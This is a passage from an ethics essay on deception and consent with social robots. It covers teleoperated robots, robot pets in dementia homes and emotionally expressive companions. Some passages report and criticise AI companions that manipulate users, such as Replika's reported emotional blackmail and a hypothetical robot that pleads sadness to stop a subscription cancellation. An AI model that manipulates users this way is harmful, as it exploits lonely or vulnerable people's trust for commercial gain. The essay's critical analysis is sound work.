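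A later experiment by other researchers, *The wizard and I* (2022), answers part of the question. In it, 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met a Nao robot once, and a person controlled the robot either openly or secretly. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much.

This result should reassure researchers who worry that honesty would spoil the interaction. But it also raises a privacy concern, because children who trust a robot as much as before may also confide in it as much as before. The experiment did not test this, since it measured how the children felt about the robot and not what they were willing to tell it.

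### Implicit consent in a dementia home

Some people cannot understand an explanation. In *Distributed agency in HRI* (2024), Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues took a robot into the common rooms of a care home where most residents had dementia, many at a severe stage. The robot looked like a small ship, with a yellow toy robot as its captain, and simulated watering plants. Two researchers controlled it remotely, and cameras recorded how 15 residents reacted over three days.

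The residents' legal guardians consented to the study. Staff also told the residents that they were taking part in a study, though the researchers were unsure how much the residents understood. Graf and colleagues do not report that anyone told the residents about the remote control.

The ethics committee at the University of Southern Denmark accepted what the researchers call "implicit consent", in which a resident's positive or neutral reaction to the robot counted as agreement and a negative reaction as withdrawal. The researchers preferred this to asking for a yes or no because explicit decisions can distress people with dementia. They kept the visits to about an hour per floor and stood ready to remove the robot if anyone seemed upset.

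This procedure is closer to assent than to informed consent. A resident who pats the captain or blows on the ship's propeller, as two men did, shows that he doesn't mind the robot's company. His behaviour can't show whether he minds the operators or the filming if he doesn't know about them. A neutral reaction is even weaker evidence, because he may not have noticed the robot. Permission for the concealed parts of the study had to come from the guardians.

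The design also gave a false impression of who was in control. The captain turned towards each part of the ship as it moved, so that it seemed to be steering. When the researchers tried the robot at a university, one student described it as "controlled by that little duck". They found no clear evidence that the care home residents believed this. The false impression was probably harmless in itself, since few people would object to a toy captain that cannot steer. Residents or their families were much more likely to care that unseen people could watch the residents.

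### Telling people about the operator

Remote operation doesn't have to be secret. In *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, researchers at a Spanish primary school told children at the outset that a person would operate the robot, and kept the operator out of sight only to avoid distracting the children. *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* goes further with a method called "Participatory Wizard of Oz", in which teenagers write the robot's material, operate it themselves and watch others use it. Operating the robot gives teenagers a much better idea of what an operator can do than only reading a consent form would.

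Companies that sell humanoid robots for the home now face the same choice. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, its $20,000 humanoid. It told buyers that NEO could not yet do every chore by itself and that they could schedule a company expert to guide it remotely through an unfamiliar one. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, who tried the robot before the launch, reported that an operator controlled it during every chore she saw it do.

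The company also said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could put parts of the home off limits and have people in the video blurred. A buyer who understands these terms avoids both mistakes about the operator, because they know that a person may be watching and that a loaded dishwasher may be that person's work rather than the robot's.

These controls do much less for anyone else in the house. As with recording, an owner can let an operator into their home but cannot consent for an adult guest. Blurring may hide what the guest looks like, but it does not hide what she says or tell her that an operator is connected. She may also assume from a promotional video that NEO does everything by itself. To decide whether to stay in the room or change the subject, she needs to know when an operator connects, either from the owner or from a signal on the robot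 that she can recognise without reading the manual.

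## A robot animal that a person with dementia takes to be alive

A technician operated the on-screen pet, but most robot animals in care homes work without an operator. The main mistake a resident can make is to think the robot is alive. In Danaher's terms, this is superficial state deception, because the fur and purring suggest the machine can feel hunger, pain or affection.

The best-known robot animal is Paro, a furry baby seal about 57 centimetres long. It blinks, tilts its head, moves its flippers and makes sounds when someone strokes it or talks to it. Paro costs about 6,000 euros, while the much simpler Joy for All cats cost 110 to 130 euros, according to *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023). Carers use robot animals to calm agitated residents, to start conversations and sometimes to coax a person out of bed. They often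 cannot use live animals instead. Most Australian care homes, for example, do not let residents keep pets, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026).

### How residents treat a robot cat

*Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how residents understand these machines. The researchers spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia homes that already used inexpensive robot cats and dogs, following the care workers on their rounds one researcher at a time. They recorded conversations with 44 care workers and 15 residents, and filmed about 200 minutes of encounters at two homes. The cats meowed, purred, stretched and raised a paw when someone pressed the sensors under their fur. The dogs barked and had a simulated heartbeat.

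Some residents treated the robots as living animals. Viviane cuddled a robot cat, invited it to sleep in her bed and told a researcher that cats need food several times a day. She noticed that it never moved, but thought this meant it was calm.

Harry was less sure. He called the cat kind, but would not pick it up in case he lifted it wrongly. He noticed that it only stared straight ahead, and eventually described such cats as "fixed" and "not mobile, but they're still great". Persson and colleagues think he had concluded that it was not real, though he still spoke of it tenderly.

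Others had fun. When a robot dog barked at Stig and Nora, they both barked back. Nora later told the researcher that Stig thought the dog was real, which suggests that she knew it wasn't.

Residents did not need to believe the robot animal was alive to enjoy it, and that belief could be distressing. One woman heard a robot cat meowing and worried that it was hungry or in pain, until the staff switched off the sound. Another resident, Eva, rejected the cat as "too childish".

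The researchers had to infer these beliefs from what people said and did, which is difficult because many people talk to things they don't think are listening, such as their cars. The homes also took part because they used robot animals, so residents elsewhere may be less receptive to them.

### "Is it alive?"

A resident's belief also depends on what carers tell her. A care worker called Flora once showed a robot cat to a resident called Elisabeth without saying what it was. Elisabeth looked astonished and asked, "Is it alive?" Flora did not tell her, but put the cat on the table, where they examined it together.

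Elisabeth then asked whether the cat peed indoors. "No, he does not pee inside", Flora said. When Elisabeth asked the cat if it was hungry, Flora explained that he did not eat. Soon Elisabeth was stroking the cat behind the ears and asking if it liked that.

Both of Flora's answers were true, and the second was a strong hint that the cat was a machine. But she encouraged the idea that it was an animal by calling it "he", and she avoided the one question that would have settled the matter. She could have confirmed the false belief by saying that the cat was alive, or corrected it by saying, "It's a robot, but you can stroke it if you like."

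Elisabeth reached out, showing that she agreed to touch the thing in front of her. If she thought it was alive, the designers had caused that belief by making the robot lifelike, and Flora had helped to maintain it. Nobody found out whether knowing the truth would have changed Elisabeth's decision. Her question suggests that she cared whether it was alive, but she might have been just as happy with a robot.

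A person with dementia may take a robot animal to be alive even after being told that it is a robot. Persson and colleagues heard second-hand about a care worker called Lucia, who told a resident called Dora that the cat was a robot. After patting it for a while, Dora noticed its ears felt oddly plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. Lucia agreed that this might be a good idea. Dora looked more closely, realised the cat was not real and asked, "But why are you tricking me?"

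Lucia had met the disclosure requirement at the start, but Dora either had not understood or had forgotten. Dora's remark about the vet gave Lucia a second chance to tell her. Until then Dora had only been mistaken, but because Lucia played along, Dora could reasonably say that Lucia had tricked her.

Swedish ethical guidelines say that carers should inform patients of a robot's actual status and abilities. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a 2021 review, likewise advises carers to introduce the animal as a robotic pet. Persson and colleagues consider such guidelines somewhat naive, because carers have to respond to a resident's feelings and a cat that might or might not be alive can give people joy. But they did not compare honest introductions with evasive ones, so their observations do not show that the joy depends on evasion. Carers can also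 be honest without interrupting a resident who is happily purring back at the robot. They can say what it is when they bring it in and answer sincere questions truthfully.

### Capacity, assent and refusal

A diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether a person can consent. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, points out that competence often varies over time and from task to task. A woman who can no longer manage her money may still be able to decide whether she wants a robot seal on her lap. But she may be unable to decide whether to join a twelve-week study of the seal, because that decision involves more information and a longer commitment.

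If a person with dementia can decide whether to use a robot animal, carers should tell her what it is and let her choose. If she cannot, a relative or guardian may give proxy consent, and her behaviour, such as reaching for the robot or pushing it away, shows whether she assents.

Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, tested a warm, wheeled companion robot with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Some residents treated LOVOT as an animal and others as a child, although it does not resemble any particular species. Before the test, the researchers held meetings where residents, relatives and staff could ask about the robot. Some residents then signed the consent form themselves, but a spouse, daughter or son signed for most residents.

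That is surprising, because the study was meant for people with mild dementia, many of whom could probably understand a simple explanation of a robot. Dinesen and colleagues do not explain how anyone decided who could sign. Perhaps the residents' dementia had progressed, or the study was too complicated for them. But a relative's signature is also easier to get, which is a poor reason to bypass someone who can decide.

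Two other studies also relied largely on relatives. One of them, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), took place in Japanese group homes.

| Study | Who signed | How residents had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Persson and colleagues, Sweden | Guardians or next of kin | Researchers regularly told them about the study and that they could abstain |
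| Dinesen and colleagues, Denmark | Some residents, but mostly a spouse, daughter or son | Anyone who refused was left out |
| Inoue and colleagues, Japan | Relatives or guardians | Staff asked them aloud where possible and left out anyone who showed aversion to Paro |

In all three studies, a resident's refusal carried weight even when someone else had signed for them. Nordgren likewise argues that carers should normally accept a "no" from a person with dementia. He says they may sometimes have to overcome it to provide food, medicine or a shower, but assistive technology is usually only a potentially beneficial extra, so there is much less reason to pressure anyone to use it. He describes hiding crushed pills in a person's food as close to coercion. A carer who hides an essential medicine this way has a much better excuse than one who passes off a robot as a kitten.

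A resident's refusal is therefore enough reason to keep the robot away, even if she has misunderstood what it is. But if she reaches for it because she thinks it is a kitten, she has shown only that she would like to hold a kitten. Her pleasure is a good reason to let her keep holding the robot, but it is not informed consent.

### Whether a relative's permission is enough

Suppose a daughter knows that the cat is a robot and agrees to it because her mother always loved cats. The daughter has no false belief about the cat, so her proxy consent can be valid. Her consent allows the home to offer her mother the robot, but it does not correct her mother's false belief. Dora complained that somebody had tricked her, and telling her that her daughter had consented would hardly have addressed that complaint.

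The daughter's permission would be a better answer if it reflected what her mother had wanted. Her mother might once have said, "If I ever get like that, give me a toy cat and don't spoil it for me." She would then have agreed in advance to be misled, much as people do when they knowingly play against a robot that feints. If she had always hated being fooled, the daughter should take that just as seriously.

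Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 professionals in dementia and old-age care in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. Most favoured recording such wishes in an advance directive while the person can still form them, but they recognised that a patient may later reject the technology, in words or by showing distress. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which Nordgren quotes, holds that neither past nor present wishes automatically take precedence. It recommends weighing how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it is causing.

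Few people will have left instructions about robot cats, so relatives usually have to guess what the person would have wanted. They may also have their own reasons to agree to one. In *Granny and the robots*, an earlier paper about robots in elder care, Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a companion robot could ease a family's guilt about leaving someone alone. They imagine a relative saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

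### The argument that the benefit depends on delusion

Some philosophers would object to the robot cat even if the whole family approved. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) argues that owners who benefit significantly from a robot pet must "systematically delude themselves" about their relationship with it. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extends the argument to robot carers and companions for older people.

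Sparrow and Sparrow start from the premise that robots cannot love or care about anyone. A person who is happier because they feel loved by a robot is therefore happy because of a mistake. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. Sparrow and Sparrow compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user convincing experiences of a much better life. They say most of us would refuse to swap our real lives for it because we want the world itself to be a certain way. They conclude that the illusion does not serve the person's interests, and may harm them, because people who are wrong about the world cannot get what they want from it.

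Whoever creates the illusion on purpose also wrongs the person. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that creating it manipulates people, even if the aim is to make them happy, and so violates the Kantian duty to respect them as ends in themselves. They add that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is, and that failing to do so is a minor moral fault.

That last duty hardly applies to someone whose illness prevents her from fulfilling it, though it may still give carers a reason not to make matters worse. The comparison with Nozick's machine is stronger, but it depends on what the resident wants. The robot can satisfy a wish for something soft to hold, but if she longs for a creature that loves her, it gives her only the appearance of one.

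In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey reply that the argument is too simple. An older person may willingly suspend disbelief, or may see the robot as something between a living thing and an object. They cite research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which children still regarded two robots as possible friends after researchers showed them the machinery. A robot can also help by giving people something to talk about. One man of 84 talked much more to his children after he began using AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and this did not require deceiving him.

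Staff in the LOVOT study described a similar case. A resident spoke to the robot as if it were a child, but one of them said, "She knows it's a robot." Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people can enjoy a robot without being deluded. They compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window, and doubt it would make a significant or lasting difference to anyone's wellbeing.

The reply works for people like Nora, who can join in the game and step out of it, but not for a woman in one of the Irish nursing homes that Koh and colleagues studied. She kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet, although she could not safely walk to the kitchen alone, and grew irritated when staff stopped her. In AusDoc's *Are we deliberately deceiving patients?*, Koh also mentions people who thought that a robot pet had died when its battery ran out. Someone who is only playing is unlikely to risk a fall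 to feed a robot or to grieve when it stops working.

### Dignity and being treated like a child

Sharkey and Sharkey also worry that robot toys infantilise older people. They draw a parallel with doll therapy, which critics accuse of treating dementia as a second childhood. They admit that dignity is hard to define, but they give a clear example of losing it. A man in hospital spent an hour and a half asking for a bottle to urinate in. When his wife complained, a nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets.

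Carers can deny people dignity without deceiving them, as happened to that man. They can also do so with a robot that fools no one. A care worker in the Swedish study compared offering a robot to someone who finds it childish with asking, "do you want a little doll in your lap?" The residents most likely to feel insulted are those who know the robot isn't alive, and the remedy for them is to take it away.

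It is harder to say whether carers also wrong a resident who is taken in but feels no insult. People can treat us disrespectfully without our noticing, for instance by laughing at us behind our backs. When Stig barked at the dog, everyone laughed together, and nobody seems to have meant any harm. But if Nora was right about what he believed, he did not fully understand what the others were laughing at. A considerate carer would at least ask whether he would have minded.

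Sharkey and Sharkey do not conclude that care homes should give up robot pets. They suggest that residents may see a robot as a clever gadget, which is more socially acceptable for an adult than a doll.

### What care staff think

Koh and colleagues analysed interviews with 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Staff who had used robot pets did not report concerns about residents treating the pets as real, and some saw this as an advantage. One argued that if residents believe in the animal, "it has to have a beneficial physical and mental benefit". Another described asking residents whether the "little kitten" was all right in its basket.

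One care professional disagreed and wanted staff to introduce the animal as a robot where possible, because she or he feared that residents would become distressed if they never saw it eat or drink.

Wangmo and colleagues found the same division. One interviewee, a self-described "unbelievably honest doctor", felt that using robots somehow deceived people. Another, who thought what matters is that the person feels comfortable, saw no ethical problem and compared the patient to a child playing with a toy car. But a child usually knows that the car is a toy, whereas the robot cat is controversial because the patient may believe it is alive. The comparison also likens an adult to a child, which is what worries critics of doll therapy.

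Care staff know the residents far better than most philosophers do, so their experience deserves weight. But only 7 of the 22 people in the Irish study had used a robot pet with residents. The interviews were originally about how to introduce the robots, so some staff may have said nothing about deception because it was not the topic. Staff also have an interest in the result, since comfortable residents make their work easier, as one of them remarked. Neither study interviewed residents.

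### How much good the robots do

The argument that wellbeing outweighs deception depends on how much the robots improve wellbeing. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. The trials included humanoid robots and child patients as well as robot animals in dementia care. When the researchers pooled the results, neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes delusions and apathy, improved significantly, but the effect size was small at 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). The other six outcomes, which included agitation, depression and quality of life, did not improve significantly.

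Even that result is fragile, because it came from six trials and leaving out any one of five of them made it statistically insignificant. The likely effect in a new setting ranged from −0.42, meaning harm, to 1.30. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence as low for these symptoms and very low for everything else, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

Reviews focused on dementia are only somewhat more encouraging. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025) reports one pooled analysis in which robots significantly improved agitation and mood but not depression or quality of life. According to *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* (2026), two of seven robot studies found that quality of life improved significantly, while another found that it declined significantly in a group using Paro.

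In the LOVOT study, residents tended to look happier after a session, but their wellbeing showed no clinically significant change over the weeks. Some residents became overstimulated, and a few cried or behaved in an extremely extroverted way.

The Japanese trial compared one hour a week with Paro to three hours a week among 85 residents over a month. Three hours reduced carers' reported burden by about 3.3 points more than one hour did, on a scale from 0 to 60. The residents' symptoms also improved more with three hours, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the pandemic ended the trial before it had recruited enough people. Since every resident spent time with Paro, the trial cannot show how the robot compares with no robot. The clearest benefit was to the carers. That is worth having, and less exhausted carers may well be kinder, but it is a weaker excuse for deceiving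 a resident than a benefit to the resident would be.

None of these results separate residents who thought the animal was alive from those who knew it was a robot, so they cannot show that the false belief adds to the benefit. An individual resident may still gain much more than the average, as Viviane perhaps did, and carers can usually see whether this happens. But a home that wants to justify misleading a resident should cite her own response rather than a general finding that robot animals work.

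### When nobody could have obtained consent

Two residents might hold the same robot cat under the same false belief and still present different moral problems.

Suppose the first woman has mild dementia and can easily understand what a robot is. A carer tells her the robot is a kitten, and she takes it, though she would have refused a toy as firmly as Eva did. Her consent is invalid because the carer concealed the fact that would have made her refuse. Neither a relative's signature nor her enjoyment of the robot changes that, because the decision was hers to make.

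The second person has severe dementia and cannot grasp the difference between a robot and a cat, even when it is explained to her. She was never able to give consent, so no lie has invalidated it. It makes little sense to ask how she would answer today if she understood. Her carers have to decide what is in her best interests, using her earlier wishes, her present reactions and the evidence of benefit.

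Carers should also consider the alternatives. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that almost anything looks good compared with having nothing to do, and that a visitor who held the resident's hand and chatted might do more for her than a robot dog. A manager in the Irish study remembered a man who connected with nobody but shared half a banana with a stray cat. The manager was sure the man would never have connected with a robot. The deception counts against the robot, so carers should choose an honest alternative if it would do the resident as much good.

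Many residents are somewhere between these two, and may understand more in the morning than in the evening. It is better to tell each resident what the robot is, see what she understands, and try again on another day than to treat them all like the second resident to spare carers some awkward conversations. A resident who asks whether the cat is alive may well understand the answer.

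## A social robot that displays emotions

Most adults who talk to a humanoid robot know that it isn't alive, but they may still come to feel that it likes them or would be hurt if they left. Suppose a man who lives alone has a companion robot that smiles when he comes in, looks at him while he talks, and says "I missed you" when he returns from a weekend away. He agreed to have the robot in his home, and these displays now influence many smaller decisions about how he treats it.

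The robot's gaze suggests that it is paying attention, and its smile suggests that it is friendly towards him. "I missed you" suggests much more, because a robot could only miss him if it had noticed his absence and been worse off for it. If he believes this, he has a reason to come home sooner next time. Berzuk and colleagues call this an illusion of reciprocity, in which a person thinks their actions affect the robot much as they would affect a human.

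### What people do for a robot that seems to care

The man may start telling the robot more. People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and Berzuk and colleagues describe research in which a machine got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. They call the machine a social robot, but the work they cite, Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), is about computers. They also mention Boxie, an MIT robot that got people to reveal a lot of personal information because it was "adorable and unthreatening".

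He may also give the robot more of his time. In another experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script that drew on their cultural background.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes a more direct test of emotional language, in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said "it would make me happy if you used my guess" than when it said that its computer vision system had counted the beans. A wrong guess about jelly beans does little harm, but a robot could make the same appeal when the consequences are more serious.

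The evidence on spending is less direct. Berzuk and colleagues warn that parasocial (one-sided) emotional bonds can encourage people to buy things, but the studies they cite are about followers of online celebrities. Companion chatbots are more similar to social robots. According to Babel and colleagues, the chatbot Replika tells users that it loves and misses them, and has used emotional blackmail to keep them talking and get them to pay for upgrades.

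Attachment to a companion affects a person's later decisions. In 2023, Replika's maker removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it eventually restored the feature for longer-standing users. Someone so attached to a product is in a weak position to refuse a price rise. People tend to respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, so a physical companion might have even more influence.

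### Eight sessions with Pepper

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested whether a robot's displays of emotion change how older people see it and how attached to it they become. They recruited 17 people from two retirement villages, where residents live independently in their own apartments. They excluded two who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function, and a third could not finish the study. The remaining nine men and five women were between 61 and 90 years old.

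Each person had eight sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot that talked for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. For ten people, Pepper displayed emotions in four sessions and not in the other four, in an order that varied between people. For the remaining four people, it never displayed emotions. To appear happy, Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger arm movements. To appear sad, it did the opposite.

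Participants filled in questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a final meeting without the robot. The questionnaires covered nine aspects of acceptance (such as trust and enjoyment), four aspects of how participants perceived the robot (such as its intelligence), and their attachment to it.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The same ten people after emotional and after plain sessions | No significant difference in acceptance, perception or attachment |
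| Those ten people and the four who met only the plain Pepper | The ten saw Pepper as more of a social entity (p = 0.046) and agreed more with "I have feelings for Pepper" (p = 0.04), but overall attachment did not differ significantly |
| Attachment over time | No significant change. It was low to medium on average, but two people were highly attached from the first measurement onwards |
| Other changes over time | People found Pepper easier to use and felt less emotionally affected by it |

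The ten were also more anxious about using the robot after the last session, though not at the final meeting.

The differences between the groups are weak evidence that emotion mattered. The researchers compared 13 aspects of acceptance and perception, and 13 independent comparisons would have nearly a 50% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference even if emotion had no effect. The null results are also weak evidence that emotion didn't matter, because a comparison of ten people with four could easily miss a real effect.

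The plain Pepper may also have displayed some emotion. The script had Pepper reply "That sounds nice" when someone described a good experience of travelling and "Sorry to hear that" when they described a bad one, and the paper does not limit these replies to the emotional version. In an earlier experiment, van Maris, Zook and colleagues, in *Ethical Considerations of (Contextually) Affective Robot Behaviour*, had Pepper tell 48 students a cheerful or sombre story about polar bear cubs, with or without matching emotional behaviour. The behaviour did not significantly affect the students' mood or their perception and acceptance of the robot. But the students rated Pepper's happiness at 4.2 out of 5 after the cheerful story and 3.7 after the sombre one.

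The researchers concluded that people project emotions onto a robot because of what it is talking about. That is plausible, but half of the cheerful stories also came with happy behaviour and half of the sombre ones with sad behaviour, so the words may not explain the whole difference. If the researchers are right, people may still think a robot has feelings after a designer removes its smile.

At the end of the retirement village study, the researchers explained its purpose and asked each person whether Pepper had been emotionally deceptive. Three of the 14, including the two who were highly attached to Pepper, thought it had. All three found this acceptable because otherwise the robot would have seemed too machinelike and unpleasant to talk to. Most of the others said they had thought of Pepper as a machine or a tool. Four people said they would miss it, but two of them had scored low on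 attachment, and the researchers suggest that they may have meant the whole experience rather than the robot.

These participants had agreed to take lessons from a robot, and the interviews suggest that its emotional behaviour would not have made them refuse. But the researchers inferred deception from ratings such as how social or intelligent Pepper seemed, and did not ask participants directly, before explaining the study, whether they thought it had feelings. An experimenter was also prompting Pepper from out of sight, so people may have overestimated how well it understood them.

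The study also did not test whether emotional behaviour leads people to share secrets or spend money. Thirteen of the participants had partners and said they did not feel lonely. The results are therefore reassuring about a robot that gives short lessons to people with company at home, but much less reassuring about a robot that tells a lonely man it missed him.

### Whether a robot must feel what it shows

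Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, thinks robots' displays of feeling trick people into believing a relationship is mutual. She accepts that simulated thinking might be thinking, but says "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". The Sharkeys also regard these displays as deception, even if nobody intended to deceive.

If they are right, the validity of consent depends on how much the false belief matters to the decision. On this view, if the man tells his robot about his divorce only because he thinks it cares, he has not validly agreed to share this with it. Someone who enjoys talking to the robot while knowing that it feels nothing has not made this mistake.

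Danaher disagrees with Turkle. His theory, ethical behaviourism, is that outward behaviour is the best evidence we have of another being's inner states, at least when deciding how to treat it. For example, his partner cannot look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by what he says and does. He thinks we should judge robots the same way.

He considers two kinds of evidence that might seem to outweigh behaviour as evidence of feelings: biology and the brain. If a robot whimpers as consistently as a dog does, he sees no good reason to dismiss its whimpering merely because it isn't made of living tissue. As for the brain, some people have much less brain tissue than usual but behave much like anyone else, and we presumably don't doubt that their feelings are real.

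For Danaher, the behaviour also has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but a robot that describes your clothes and follows you with its gaze gives better evidence of sight. A robot that is sometimes affectionate and sometimes works against your interests may be a false friend. If a robot's behaviour is complete and consistent, he thinks its affection isn't deceptive merely because it comes from a robot, and a user who treats it as a friend isn't necessarily mistaken.

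Danaher is making an argument about evidence and takes no position on whether mental states are anything more than behaviour. A person could therefore have good grounds for believing that a robot missed him and still be wrong. Having good grounds means he isn't foolish, but it doesn't make his consent valid. On Dougherty's account, Courtney had not agreed to store Stalin's old skis in her basement, even though she had no reason to suspect that they had been his.

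The manufacturer may also have evidence that the user lacks. Suppose its programmers made the robot say "I missed you" after any day without use. They know it would say this whether or not it felt anything, so the line is as uninformative as the movement of a robot that always looks away. Danaher could reply that human affection also has causes, and that knowing them doesn't make it fake. This defence works better for a robot whose affection influences everything it does than for one with a single scripted line.

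Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, think critics like Turkle are wrong to look for an inner state behind each emotional cue. In their view, emotions help two or more agents coordinate their behaviour, and whether a cue is true or false depends on how well it helps them coordinate. People react to such cues immediately, without first working out what the other party feels. Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that using humanlike cues in robots "does not require any false beliefs".

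This is convincing for a smile that someone returns without thinking, but less so for "I missed you", which people normally understand as a claim about what happened while they were away.

Their view also raises a different problem for consent. If an emotional reaction doesn't depend on a false belief, the person may satisfy the understanding requirement, but telling them the truth won't stop the reaction, so we have to ask whether they are choosing freely. Berzuk and colleagues argue that a person has not consented if the decision was never truly theirs, however well informed they were. Taken broadly, this would invalidate consent whenever someone's charm led us to agree. They accept that much influence is harmless, so their argument needs some threshold, as Manson's account of deception does.

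Another view is that people treat emotional machines as interactive fiction. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that this idea offers some insight into how people use chatbots but does not resolve concerns such as dependency and exploitation. That seems right for robots too. A reader can cry over a novel without any false belief, but a robot, unlike a novel, can be designed to sell her a subscription while she is upset.

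### When affection helps to sell something

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane on behalf of the handsome Christian. She falls in love with a version of Christian who does not exist, and learns too late that the letters expressed Cyrano's feelings.

Suppose the companion robot requires a monthly fee, and when its owner tries to cancel, it says, "I'd be so sad without you." He agrees to pay for another month because he believes the robot would suffer, a belief the company caused by writing the line. If he would have cancelled had he known that the robot would not suffer, that fact was a deal-breaker.

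Danaher can criticise the company in two ways. If the robot generally works against its owner's interests, its affection fails the test of consistency. If the affection conceals that the robot is designed to sell subscriptions, that is hidden state deception, which he condemns.

Danaher would find it harder to criticise a better-designed robot. Suppose a robot is affectionate every day, gives good advice, and comes with a clear notice that the company profits when owners stay. Its behaviour is consistent and the company has disclosed its aim, so Danaher's tests would seem to allow the owner to treat the robot's sadness as genuine and his payment as kindness to a friend. But the company has a commercial reason to make the robot's affection consistent, so the more successful the product is, the better it will do on those tests.

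On Bromwich and Millum's account, the company could not rely on this payment if it knew that the sadness was only a script and had reason to think the owner was paying to prevent it. It is enough that the company is deliberately encouraging a belief it knows is false about this robot. There is no need to prove that robots can never feel sad.

Berzuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing robot makers to bars. A bar profits from selling alcohol, which weakens customers' judgement, so the law makes it partly responsible for their safety. They argue that companies should likewise be accountable for the risks they create when they use a robot's social behaviour to make people less cautious.

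### Applying social rules to a known machine

Telling people that the robot is a machine may not be enough to protect their autonomy. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) discusses the threat to autonomy when people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human or an AI. A 2025 article by Marchegiani extends the concern to people who know they are talking to a chatbot. According to Babel and colleagues' summary, false beliefs about chatbots' humanlike qualities can still undermine these users' autonomy by leading them to misapply social norms.

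The norm that we should answer openness with openness makes sense between people because both make themselves vulnerable. A robot that shares a "secret" has nothing to lose, so its user owes it nothing in return. He may still tell it something private because staying silent feels rude, even though he would readily say that it is only a machine.

A review of the ethics of humanlike chatbots by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) cites research showing that people routinely apply social norms to computers they know aren't human. Misplaced norms can also make people refuse help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that users may feel embarrassed or ashamed in front of a robot, which can prevent it from doing its job. For instance, a patient might turn down a robot's help with washing because he doesn't want it to see him naked. If it has no camera and cannot judge him, his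 reason for refusing is as poor as the other user's reason for disclosing.

However, following a social norm does not prove that someone holds a false belief. Many people thank a voice assistant out of habit. Marchegiani's argument is strongest where the norm affects an important decision, such as whether to share a secret.

The deal-breaker test works poorly in these cases because the person already knows the truth. A more useful test would compare what people decide with and without the emotional display, as in the jelly bean experiment.

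### Four levels of humanlike deception

In April 2026, Babel and colleagues proposed a framework for deciding how humanlike a robot or AI system should be. Its four levels depend on whether the system claims to have human characteristics, agency or a self. Agency means pursuing goals independently, and a self is a lasting identity with its own feelings and desires.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
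|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery and similar work |
| 1: transparent | Human characteristics, while reminding users that it is a machine | A humanoid that says it is just a robot | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Human characteristics and agency | A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning |
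| 3: explicit | Human characteristics, agency and a self | Replika, which says it misses users | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

A system's level depends on what it claims, not on what users believe. A vacuum cleaner would go from Level 0 to Level 3 if it said "I love to vacuum!" It could drop to Level 1 by adding that it was joking and that robots can't really love things.

Babel and colleagues describe Level 1 as a transparent attempt at informed consent and sum up its message as "I am a machine, but you may believe whatever you like." This can satisfy part of the disclosure requirement, but it doesn't establish that the user has understood or agreed to anything. A surgeon who described an operation's risks and added that the patient could believe whatever he liked would not have obtained informed consent. A reminder can also come too late, such as after the user has shared a secret,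 and it leaves out who will receive the recording. If Marchegiani is right, the user may not change his behavior even when the reminder is well timed and he understands it.

Besides reminders, Babel and colleagues want explicit consent from the user or a guardian first, at every level. The person would give it in a dialogue with the machine about who is involved, the system's goals, the methods it may use and the risks. The dialogue would include example scenarios to check that the person is not just signing automatically. This is much better than a line in a user agreement.

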